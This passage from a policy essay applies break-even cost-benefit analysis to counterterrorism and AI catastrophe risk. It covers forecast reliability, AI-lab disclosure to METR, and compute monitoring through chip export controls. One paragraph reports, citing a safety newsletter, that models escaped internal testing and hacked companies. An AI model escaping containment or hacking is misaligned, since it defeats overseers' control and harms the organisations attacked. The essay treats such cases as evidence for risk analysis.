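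Farber also warned against asking only whether the harm is more likely than not to exceed the threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that a measure costs $1 billion and has a 90% chance of preventing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing $20 billion in losses. It will probably fail to pay for itself, but its expected benefit is $2 billion. Analysts should instead compare the threshold with the probability-weighted average of the possible values, which brings back the difficulty of estimating rare disasters.

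Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, welcomed break-even analysis as long as it doesn't divert effort from measuring benefits. Sunstein accepted that in rare cases even a well-run analysis won't give officials a reason to prefer one option. They may then have to "pick," as a shopper picks one of two identical cans, although courts would normally treat such a choice by an agency as arbitrary and unlawful. Or they may have to "opt," making a decision so large that it changes the values by which they would judge it.

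### Who should have to prove the case?

When the evidence doesn't show whether a threshold is met, the decision may depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a hypothetical surveillance power costs $100 million a year, counting every kind of cost, and is meant to stop attacks that each cause $5 billion in losses. To break even, it must prevent at least one attack every 50 years, but informed people can agree only that it would prevent one every 20 to 200 years. Neither side can prove its case, so the government will get the power only if the burden of proof falls on opponents.

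Either rule can be costly. If the power would prevent one attack every 20 years, refusing it loses $150 million a year. If it would prevent one every 200 years, granting it wastes $75 million a year. Someone who thinks the two rates equally likely would expect a gross benefit of about $138 million a year and grant the power. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis thus places the burden of proof on neither side, so anyone who wants to assign it needs a further reason.

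The usual reason for putting the burden on opponents is that proof may come too late. This is the precautionary principle, which environmental treaties apply to serious or irreversible harm. *Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) argued that the US government adopted the same principle for national security in 2002. Before the invasion of Iraq, the United States and Britain said Saddam Hussein had to prove that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles of such weapons.

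Stern and Wiener objected that precaution reduces one kind of error by increasing another. A government that acts on weak evidence will miss fewer real threats but will act more often against threats that don't exist, and its actions create new risks. Sunstein's *Beyond Cheneyism and Snowdenism* (2016) made a similar point about surveillance. Supporters of surveillance want precautions against attacks and opponents want precautions against the loss of privacy and liberty, so each side concentrates on only some of the risks.

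Mueller and Stewart put the burden of proof on those who want the spending, arguing that anyone who expects terrorists to become far more destructive than in the past should explain why. But political incentives favor more security, as the journalist James Fallows has pointed out. A politician who supports more security can't be proved wrong, because they can credit the measures for a quiet year and cite an attack as evidence that the country needs more of them. A politician who wants less security will get the blame for any attack.

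There are two good reasons to put the burden of proof on those who seek a new power. First, they usually hold the secret evidence, so they can prove their case to a reviewer with security clearance, while opponents can't disprove a claim they aren't allowed to examine. Second, an unnecessary power is hard to withdraw because of the incentives Fallows described. Both reasons are weaker if the power expires unless legislators renew it and if the threatened harm is too large to recover from.

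A government could be required to show, though not with certainty, that the expected benefit exceeds the full cost, using a range of attack frequencies that it can defend to independent reviewers. Stern and Wiener proposed a White House office to review counterterrorism measures before the government adopts them, much as OIRA already does for health and environmental rules. Its reviewers would consider the risks that each measure creates as well as those it reduces.

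## What changes when the harm is an AI catastrophe?

Suppose the United States spends $1 billion a year on a measure against an AI disaster that would cost $1 trillion. C / L is 0.001, so the measure breaks even if it lowers the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points a year, or prevents one such disaster every thousand years. Now suppose the disaster would kill all 340 million Americans. At $13 million per life, a little below the Department of Transportation's current value, L is about $4,400 trillion. The measure then breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance by about one in 4.4 million.

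Mueller and Stewart's results were persuasive because their thresholds were so high. Few people believe that the extra counterterrorism spending prevents 750 small bombings a year. When the harm is extinction, the threshold is so low that almost any measure passes, because nobody can show that a measure fails to reduce the risk by one in 4.4 million. Spending the whole $75 billion a year would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of extinction by one in 59,000.

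### Why passing means so little

In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, the resignation brought AI risk to public attention. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, agreed with the warning. According to The State of AI, an online publication, he put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade at more than 10%.

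Spread evenly over ten years, that is at least 1% a year. A measure that cut a 1% yearly risk by only a hundredth, to 0.99%, would be worth 0.01 × 0.01 × $4.4 quadrillion, or about $440 billion a year. That is nearly six times the increase in counterterrorism spending that Mueller and Stewart studied.

By the same arithmetic, removing the whole 1% risk would be worth $44 trillion a year, which is more than the United States produces annually. The formula doesn't work here because the value of a statistical life applies only to small reductions in risk.

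The cost side can grow very large too, because an analyst who counts deaths from AI must also count the deaths AI would have prevented. If a rule delayed by one year a medical treatment that would save 100,000 Americans annually (an invented figure), the lost lives would cost $1.3 trillion. To break even, the rule would have to lower that year's chance of extinction by one in 3,400 instead of one in 4.4 million.

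With such a low threshold, tiny unintended harms matter as much as tiny benefits. A safety rule might push AI development into countries with weaker safeguards, or give officials a power they later abuse. Suppose a rule has a 60% chance of lowering the yearly extinction risk by one in 100,000 and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is about $9 billion a year. If the chances were reversed, it would do about $9 billion a year of expected harm. People who disagree about such a rule mostly need to settle whether it reduces extinction risk at all, which the break-even threshold doesn't show.

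### Jones's model of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output to limit a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think AI poses at least as great a risk over the next decade. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than the country's yearly output of about $85,000 a person.

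In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. The person cares only about their own life. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more, δ is the risk of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of their yearly consumption. Jones considered η = 0.01, δ = 1% and V = 180 to be cautious values. Multiplying them gives 0.018, so s is about 1.8% of GDP.

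For a fuller calculation, Jones assumed that the risk of extinction after ten years is 1%, that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. With these values, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3% of GDP a year.

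Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including an initial risk from 0% to 2%. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP. In 33% of the runs the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

These results conflict with the $10 million value of life used to calculate them. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 a year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point. That is about $40 million for each expected life saved. The results conflict apparently because the model compares the benefit with only one year's lost consumption, although the spending lasts ten years.

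A break-even calculation supports the same conclusion. The United States produces about $29 trillion a year. If spending that much lowers the risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point, each $1 billion lowers it by about one in 12 million. If a life is valued at $10 million, $1 billion must lower the risk by at least one in 3.4 million to break even. On Jones's central assumptions, the spending would fail the test even though the harm is extinction.

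Jones had no data on how well such spending works, so the 15.8% and the failure are both weak evidence. The $100,000 per person is still a useful upper limit on what eliminating a 1% risk would be worth.

Slides by Jones (2025) summarize a related model, in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. People who are not very risk averse would accept a 33% chance of extinction for that growth. For more risk-averse people, the acceptable chance falls to 2% or less, because they gain little from extra consumption when they are already rich. If AI also halved death rates, even they would accept a chance of about 25%, since a death from cancer is as bad for them as a death from AI. These figures depend heavily on how people value extra wealth, but they show why a measure that delays AI could mean forgoing very large benefits.

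### Shulman and Thornley's case for prevention

Many arguments for preventing extinction rely on the value of all the people who might live in the future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on prevention even if future generations don't count. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

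They took their risk estimates mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of disaster over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give a 17% chance of at least one disaster over the century, or about 1.85% a decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade would be about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

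Shulman and Thornley then proposed a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They argued that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation runs as follows:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so a reduction of 0.1 points saves an expected 181,500 American lives.
- At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation was using, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
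- If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The package therefore passes, and it would still break even with a reduction of 0.062 points. Shulman and Thornley thought 0.5 points was a better estimate. With that reduction, and with a life valued at $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The package is mostly about pandemics. Its listed costs total about $320 billion, including at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. On the same cautious assumptions, that $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe over the decade by about one in 65,000. It would be easy to accept that the AI spending meets this threshold if anyone could show that it has an effect, but Shulman and Thornley justified the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk only for the package as a whole.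 They asked readers to imagine many worlds that fit the evidence, and claimed that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

They assumed that each $1 billion of their package lowers an American's risk of death by about one in 720,000, compared with one in 12 million in Jones's central case. Both figures are judgments, and the sixteenfold gap between them is enough to change the verdict from fail to pass.

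For pandemics, Shulman and Thornley had a second argument that did not depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so the measures would have to prevent only a fifth of them to achieve that reduction. AI has never caused a disaster on that scale, so it has no comparable record.

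### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), they argued that a forecaster who wants to persuade a skeptic needs either past cases or a reliable theory. Car insurers have records of millions of past accidents. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but they can estimate how often one occurs from thousands of small impacts and the laws of physics. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither past cases nor a reliable theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard these forecasters' estimates as guesses.

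These guesses vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) tried to persuade one another. The table below shows the estimates Narayanan and Kapoor reported for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, plus a hypothetical last row. The last column shows how much of the risk a $1 billion measure would have to remove to break even, if the risk is the same every year and L is $4.4 quadrillion.

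| Forecast | Chance of extinction by 2100 | Share of the risk to remove |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 75th percentile | 12% | 0.015% |
| AI experts, median | 3% | 0.06% |
| AI experts, 25th percentile | 0.25% | 0.7% |
| Superforecasters, 75th percentile | 1% | 0.2% |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters, 25th percentile | close to zero (0.12% at most) | about 1.5% or more |
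| One in a million | 0.0001% | more than 100% |

Break-even analysis partly answers the objection. The AI experts' estimates in the table differ by a factor of 48, but a measure that removes 1% of the risk would pass on all three, and on the superforecasters' median, so an official wouldn't need to know which of those estimates was right. But the same measure would fail on the superforecasters' 25th percentile. If the true chance is one in a million, even a perfect measure would fail, and Narayanan and Kapoor argued that nobody can rule out a chance that low by checking forecasters' records.

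To explain why, they imagined two forecasters. One always gives the true probability of an event. The other does the same, but never gives an estimate below 1%. The second forecaster exaggerates every risk below 1%, yet detecting the difference would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A good record of forecasting elections or wars is therefore little evidence that someone's estimate of extinction risk is accurate.

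Narayanan and Kapoor also suspected that the estimates were too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Their last objection was that a democratic government's legitimacy depends on justifying its policies to the people they burden, and it can't do that with a number nobody can explain.

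One reader commented on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They wanted policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked for policies that also help if it is high. The comment is a fair objection to their view on restrictions, but it doesn't make the forecasts any better.

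Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argued in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for unique events can be useful for policy. Numbers make disagreements visible, and forecasts of AI progress at least let people check who has been right. Officials who refuse to state a probability still act as if the risk were above or below some level, and break-even analysis identifies that level.

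When estimates of the risk vary widely, the average is the right number for a risk-neutral government to use, for the reason that Farber gave. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, estimated the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% but warned that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. A few very high possibilities can pull up the average even if the risk is probably low. For example, if there is a 10% chance that the yearly risk is 1% and a 90% chance that it is practically zero, the average is 0.1%, and removing a thousandth of that risk is worth $4.4 billion a year. But the 10% is itself a guess, and almost the whole benefit depends on it.

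A second reader pointed out that estimates of extinction risk usually allow for what people will do to prevent it, whereas p in the formula should be the probability without the measure. Analysts of climate change can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. It is harder to say what AI development would look like without any safety work, because AI companies already work on making their systems controllable to satisfy customers, who want products that do as they are told. An analyst can avoid part of this problem by asking forecasters for two estimates, one with a specific measure and one without it.

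### Capping the loss and testing smaller disasters

An analyst can cap the assumed loss, L, so that the possibility of extinction doesn't determine every result. The break-even thresholds are still demanding: a $1 billion measure must lower the yearly chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points if the cap is $1 trillion, and by 1 percentage point if it is $100 billion. Terrorism analysts sometimes have to assume a maximum attack size too, because the average loss may otherwise be infinite.

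A cap leaves out the harm that many supporters of AI oversight most want to prevent, so it works best as a second test alongside the full calculation. Supporters and critics don't need to agree about extinction if a measure passes with the cap. If it passes only without the cap, legislators should know that the case for it depends on the risk of extinction.

Counting only people alive today is a less arbitrary limit. Shulman and Thornley did this partly because they thought voters would reject the extreme sacrifices that could follow from giving full weight to every future generation. In Jones's model, adding even one future generation the size of today's population raises optimal spending from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%.

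Testing several sizes of disaster separately is more informative. The table shows what a $1 billion measure would have to achieve if it prevented disasters of only one size.

| Disaster | Loss | Disasters the measure must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | $1 billion | one a year |
| Major incident | $10 billion | one every 10 years |
| National disaster | $100 billion | one every 100 years |
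| Extreme disaster | $1 trillion | one every 1,000 years |
| Disaster as costly as Covid-19 | $16 trillion | one every 16,000 years |
| Death of all Americans | $4.4 quadrillion | one every 4.4 million years |

Experience can show whether the first two rows are plausible, but no amount of it will show whether the last row is. A few years without a $1 billion incident, for example, would be evidence against a claim that one happens every year.

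The benefits of preventing different disasters add up, as they do for terrorist attacks. As an invented example, suppose that without the measure there would be a $1 billion incident every two years, a $10 billion incident every twenty years and a $100 billion disaster every five hundred years. The measure prevents 40% of the first, 20% of the second and 10% of the third. The benefits are $200 million, $100 million and $20 million a year, or $320 million in all. The other $680 million needed to break even has to come from preventing still larger disasters. If extinction is the only larger disaster counted, the measure must lower the yearly chance of extinction by about one in 6.5 million.

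Legislators can see from this breakdown that preventing disasters of a kind they can study would cover about a third of the cost, and that the rest depends on preventing extinction. However, the analyst must estimate r separately for each size of disaster, because a rule that stops criminals from using AI for fraud may prevent many $1 billion incidents but do nothing about a system that escapes human control.

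### Ranking measures without a probability

Officials who can't agree on the risk may still be able to agree on which measure to adopt first. If two measures reduce the same risk, the ratio of benefit to cost is p × L × r₁ / C₁ for one and p × L × r₂ / C₂ for the other. The p × L cancels when the analyst compares them, leaving r₁ / C₁ and r₂ / C₂. Cockpit doors, for example, reduce risk more per dollar than air marshals, so they rank higher whatever the chance of a hijacking.

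Suppose, using invented figures, that security rules to prevent the theft of an AI model cost $200 million a year and remove 2% of the risk of a particular catastrophe, while inspections of AI developers cost $1 billion a year and remove 5%. The security rules cost $100 million for each 1% of the risk removed, and the inspections $200 million. The security rules rank first whether the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1% or one in a million.

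The method has limits:

- **It doesn't show whether any measure is worth its cost.** If the chance of catastrophe is low enough, a government should adopt neither.
- **Both measures must reduce the same harm.** If the security rules prevent terrorists from misusing AI and the inspections prevent a loss of human control, each has its own p and L, and these don't cancel.
- **The measures may overlap.** Once the government has adopted the first, the analyst has to recalculate how much the second would add.

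To rank the options, the analyst still has to estimate r. If the inspections actually removed 12% of the risk, they would cost $83 million per point and rank first. For AI, r may be as hard to estimate as p, but it is easier to study in parts. For example, testers can try to steal a model before and after a company improves its security, but they can't run a similar test to measure how likely civilization is to end.

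### What can replace a record of attacks?

Mueller and Stewart could compare their thresholds with the 54 cases of Islamist terrorism in the United States after September 11. Some smaller AI incidents can serve a similar purpose. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped internal testing and hacked companies. These cases are direct evidence that containment can fail. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, an analyst must also estimate how often such a failure would cause enormous damage, and no past case shows that.

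Incidents need to be counted carefully because databases also record warnings. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry on the September warnings from Anthropic, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), which classes them as a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because nobody had yet been harmed. An analyst who counted hazards as incidents would get a higher estimate of p whenever people became more worried.

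Warnings from insiders are a different kind of evidence. Critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would protect them from competitors. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) answered in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that they had spoken to dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded increasingly alarmed and had seen models that the public had not. These warnings are a good reason to investigate, but they don't provide a value for p.

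Surveys of insiders have their own problems. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey about how the company's models were being used. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the survey.

Capability tests are more useful for setting an upper limit on p. If a model can't carry out any of the steps in a particular route to catastrophe, it can't cause one that way, regardless of what forecasters think. A model that can carry out those steps might still never cause harm, so the tests can be used to show that p is close to zero, but not to measure how high it is. They also need repeating for each new model, because it may be able to do what the last one couldn't.

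A government could use forecasts of measurable milestones, such as test scores or effects on the economy, to decide when to recalculate a threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted these forecasts because people can check them within a few years.

### When the evidence is withheld

Much of the best evidence belongs to the companies a government would regulate. From August to October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this unusually good access included test scores for unreleased models, but that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

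Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR had confidently ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation and thought AI itself was the likely cause.

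Readers can't check this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to say where redactions affected its conclusions, and it listed what it could and couldn't discuss. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

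Redactions on this scale are avoidable. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models. They withheld nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

A break-even analysis can include the uncertainty about speed as a range. Suppose a dangerous capability would have taken ten years to develop at the old pace (an invented figure). If the new pace continues, it will take about eight years at 1.3 times the old speed, five at twice the speed, and just over three at three times the speed. If the total risk is the same in each case and is spread over these periods, the highest yearly risk is a little more than twice the lowest. This difference is small compared with the 48-fold gap between the AI experts in the forecasting tournament, so full disclosure would do little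 to settle whether a $1 billion measure passes the break-even test when the harm is extinction.

Disclosure matters more for deciding when to act. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reported that in the private version, the company called a speedup of more than a factor of 2 plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An official who had read only the public version could have waited too long to act.

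Anthropic's reason for secrecy has some merit, because publishing the details could speed up other developers and raise the risk. But a government reviewer could see the details in confidence, as reviewers with security clearance do in terrorism cases. The reviewer could then publish a range for each number in the analysis without revealing the evidence behind it. If a company refused to show the reviewer that evidence, officials could use the most cautious value in the range until it did.

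## What would monitoring of computing power have to achieve?

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months, so a government that knows who has those chips also knows who could train such a model. As an invented example, suppose a monitoring program costs $500 million a year and removes 15% of the risk of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The program breaks even if the disaster would otherwise happen once every 300 years. The 15% is the hardest number to defend, because it depends on how much of the dangerous work happens on chips the government can track and on what officials do when they notice that work.

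### What governments can monitor

Export licenses show the US government who buys advanced chips abroad. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security made these licenses easier to get for sales of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China and Macau. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review and, in exchange, requires more information from exporters. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, exporters must describe how the buyer screens its own customers and list the remote users the buyer plans to serve in China and certain other countries.

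Chips can also move after a sale. The Chip Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would require a way to check that exported chips stay where they should. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips as options.

Developers don't need to own chips, because they can rent them from cloud companies. In 2009, the US Bureau of Industry and Security decided that export controls didn't cover rented computing power, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, narrows this gap. Exporters now need a license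 to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know that the data center will supply a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance," the bureau's measure of chip capacity. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) equates that to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. Data centers that share work over a network count as one.

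Officials can also ask about the training itself. In the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and to report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

### Coverage, detection and response

Monitoring prevents a disaster only if the dangerous work takes place on chips that the program covers, someone notices it, and officials stop it in time. The risk reduction is the product of these three shares:

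r = coverage × detection × response

In the invented program, 60% of the dangerous work happens on covered chips. Officials notice half of that and stop half of what they notice, so r is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. The break-even frequency is then:

p* = $500 million / ($1 trillion × 0.15) = 0.0033 a year, or one disaster every 300 years

The program itself would have to prevent one disaster every 2,000 years (C / L).

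Small uncertainties about each share combine into a large uncertainty about r. If each share could be from 0.3 to 0.8, r could be from 0.027 to 0.51, and the break-even frequency would range from one disaster every 54 years to one every 1,000 years.

Coverage means the share of the danger that monitoring reaches. A program could track 90% of the world's chips and still miss most of the risk if the most reckless developers used the other 10%. Many chips are already untracked. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates that over a million downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through gray markets since October 2022. The Chip Security Act would do little about chips like these. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version that applies to chips that companies export or transfer and gives the Commerce Department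 up to a year to impose the requirement.

Detection should be easier for large groups of chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues that location checks deter smuggling most strongly at big data centers, where smugglers would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. If each smuggled chip had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one would be about 10% for a group of 100 chips and 99% for a group of 5,000. How well inspections work depends more on timing. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be a surprise.

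The response has to be fast as well as firm. The November rule gives data centers that already serve Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a license or face future export restrictions. Ninety days is reasonable notice for a business, but a developer could finish training a model in that time.

The three shares also tend to be low for the same developers. A company with something to hide will try harder to stay outside the program and, if it is inside, to avoid detection. An analyst who measures detection among cooperative companies will therefore overestimate r, much as averaging capable terrorists with inept ones gives the wrong expected loss.

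### When training needs fewer chips

A fixed threshold covers less each year if developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. Suppose a dangerous model takes 6,000 chips to train today, and better methods halve that number every year. After three years it takes 750 chips, and after four it takes 375, so a program that tracks only groups of more than 750 chips would miss it. The table shows what happens to the invented $500 million program as its coverage falls and the other two shares stay at one-half.

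| Share of dangerous work covered | Risk reduction | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15% | one disaster every 300 years |
| 30% | 7.5% | one every 150 years |
| 10% | 2.5% | one every 50 years |
| 2% | 0.5% | one every 10 years |

The program must still prevent one disaster every 2,000 years, but it can do so only if disasters would be far more frequent without it. A program that easily breaks even in its first year can fail to do so a few years later, even if its budget stays the same.

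Developers have several ways to save computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.AI has released a model with 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Z.AI says it performs as well as models with two to three trillion. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a Reuters story, warned that wider use of distillation could undercut the US chip controls.

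The strongest argument for monitoring despite these gains is that the first developer to build a dangerous model will probably need far more chips than later ones. In the example, the government would detect the 6,000-chip version three years before anyone could build an equivalent model with 750. It could use that time to prepare defenses, such as fixing the software flaws the model could exploit. The benefit of monitoring then depends on whether anyone acts on the warning.

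Regulators can also lower the threshold. Under the 2024 proposal, the Commerce Department would have updated the technical trigger for reports as technology advanced, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*. A lower threshold restores coverage, but it applies to more companies that pose no danger and raises the cost.

### What the official cost estimates include

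The Commerce Department estimated that the 2024 proposal would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. Much of the uncertainty was about how many companies the rule would affect. For one part of the estimate, the department used 25 companies at the low end and 1,837 at the high end. At the high end, 84% of the cost came from running and updating the programs that identify customers. The estimate covered staff time but did not include lost business or privacy.

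Even the simpler figures need checking. The department put the government's own cost at $409,200, but its assumptions give $1.02 million. It assumed that two employees would each spend ten hours on each of 500 notifications, at $102.30 an hour.

The department lacked the data to put a value on the benefits, but it could still have published a threshold. If a serious cyberattack costs $1 billion (an invented figure), the rule would have to prevent one every six years to break even at the highest cost estimate, and one every 3,700 years at the lowest. With an r of 15%, the rule would break even at the highest estimate if there would otherwise be slightly more than one such attack a year. Readers could have compared that rate with the attacks they knew about.

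The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), explains the rule's purpose but gives no figure for its costs or benefits. Companies will bear most of the cost. Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories have to investigate who owns their customers, and some will lose business.

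Such costs are easy to overstate. For example, Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia after the bureau announced the rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. But the data center can rent the chips to someone else. The Business Times reports that Asian data centers are looking for American clients, and that the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 has fallen 7% since the end of October, from $7.72 to $7.19. If the Indonesian data center rented out the same capacity for 7% less, it would lose about $10 million, not $150 million.

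The January 2025 framework, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was far broader and would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes its aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accept security conditions. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the bureau announced that it wouldn't enforce the framework. The November rule formally repealed it. Since the bureau never enforced it, nobody can compare its forecast costs with actual results. Companies may still have spent money preparing for it, so an analyst estimating the benefits of a new monitoring power should allow for the chance that the next administration will drop it.

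The Congressional Budget Office (2026), which estimates the costs of bills for Congress, concluded only that complying with the Chip Security Act would cost companies less than $214 million a year, a legal threshold for costly mandates. If compliance cost the full $214 million and r were 15%, the bill would break even against a $1 trillion disaster that would otherwise happen once every 700 years.

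Congress may soon ask for better cost estimates. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would have the Commerce Department analyze the costs of chip security mechanisms and recommend a cost-effective set. The department could rank the mechanisms by how much smuggling each detects per dollar. The bill is one of three on chip security that senators may add to the annual defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee has backed stricter limits on chip sales to China.

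### Slowing a rival and preventing a catastrophe

The November rule already seems to be affecting Chinese developers. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If the longer gap lasted, its next major model would arrive six months late and the one after it a year late. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag behind competitors at up to nine months.

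The rule did not cause all of this. Moonshot had paused new subscriptions in July because it was short of chips (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Z.AI's next flagship model is late partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking distillation. The baseline for judging the rule has to include both the shortage and the blocking.

Delaying a Chinese model also wouldn't necessarily prevent a catastrophe. The bureau wants to keep Chinese companies from training models that could support weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation. Reducing those risks is a real security benefit, but it needs its own estimates of frequency, loss and risk reduction. The rule doesn't limit what American companies train at home, so it wouldn't make a disaster caused by one of their models any less likely.

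A delay can still reduce the risk of catastrophe a little. As an invented example, suppose a $1 trillion disaster would otherwise happen once every 300 years, and Chinese developers account for 10% of the risk. The expected loss is $3.3 billion a year from all developers and $330 million from Chinese developers, so delaying the Chinese developers by six months avoids about $170 million. That is a one-time benefit unless the delay keeps growing. The benefit could be much larger if American companies used their longer lead to slow down and test their models, and could be zero if they kept racing one another.

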